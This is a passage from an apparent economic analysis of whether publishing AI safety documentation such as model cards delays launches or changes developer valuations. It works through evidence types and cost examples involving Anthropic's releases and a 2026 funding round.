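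If the developer could have hidden the report from investors altogether, it would count the whole $4 billion as a cost of publishing. That would be true for its owners, but the first $3 billion is what investors would have overpaid without the report.

| Evidence | Would suggest a cost | Would suggest no cost | Would suggest a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch records | Finished models often wait for the card | The card is almost always ready before the other work | Regulators or partners approve documented models sooner |
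| Release intervals after a law | Newly covered developers slow down relative to others with similar research speed | The groups change by nearly the same amount | Newly covered developers speed up relative to similar ones |
| Investors' offers | Offers fall when investors learn the report will be public | Offers stay the same | Offers rise |

A finding of "no difference" is useful only if the estimate is precise. If the estimate were zero days with a margin of error of 20 days either way, publishing safety documentation could still delay a release by nearly three weeks. That delay could cost Anthropic almost $0.3 billion if the new model added 10% to revenue. With a margin of one day, the loss would be at most about $15 million per launch.

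Publishing safety documentation could also hurt a developer on one measure and help it on the other. Suppose cards delayed each Anthropic launch by two days, at a cost of about $29 million per launch, but raised the company's valuation by 0.1%. In a round the size of the one in May 2026, the higher valuation would be worth about $65 million to existing owners. That gain would cover the cost of two delayed launches, but a developer that released seven models between rounds would still lose money.
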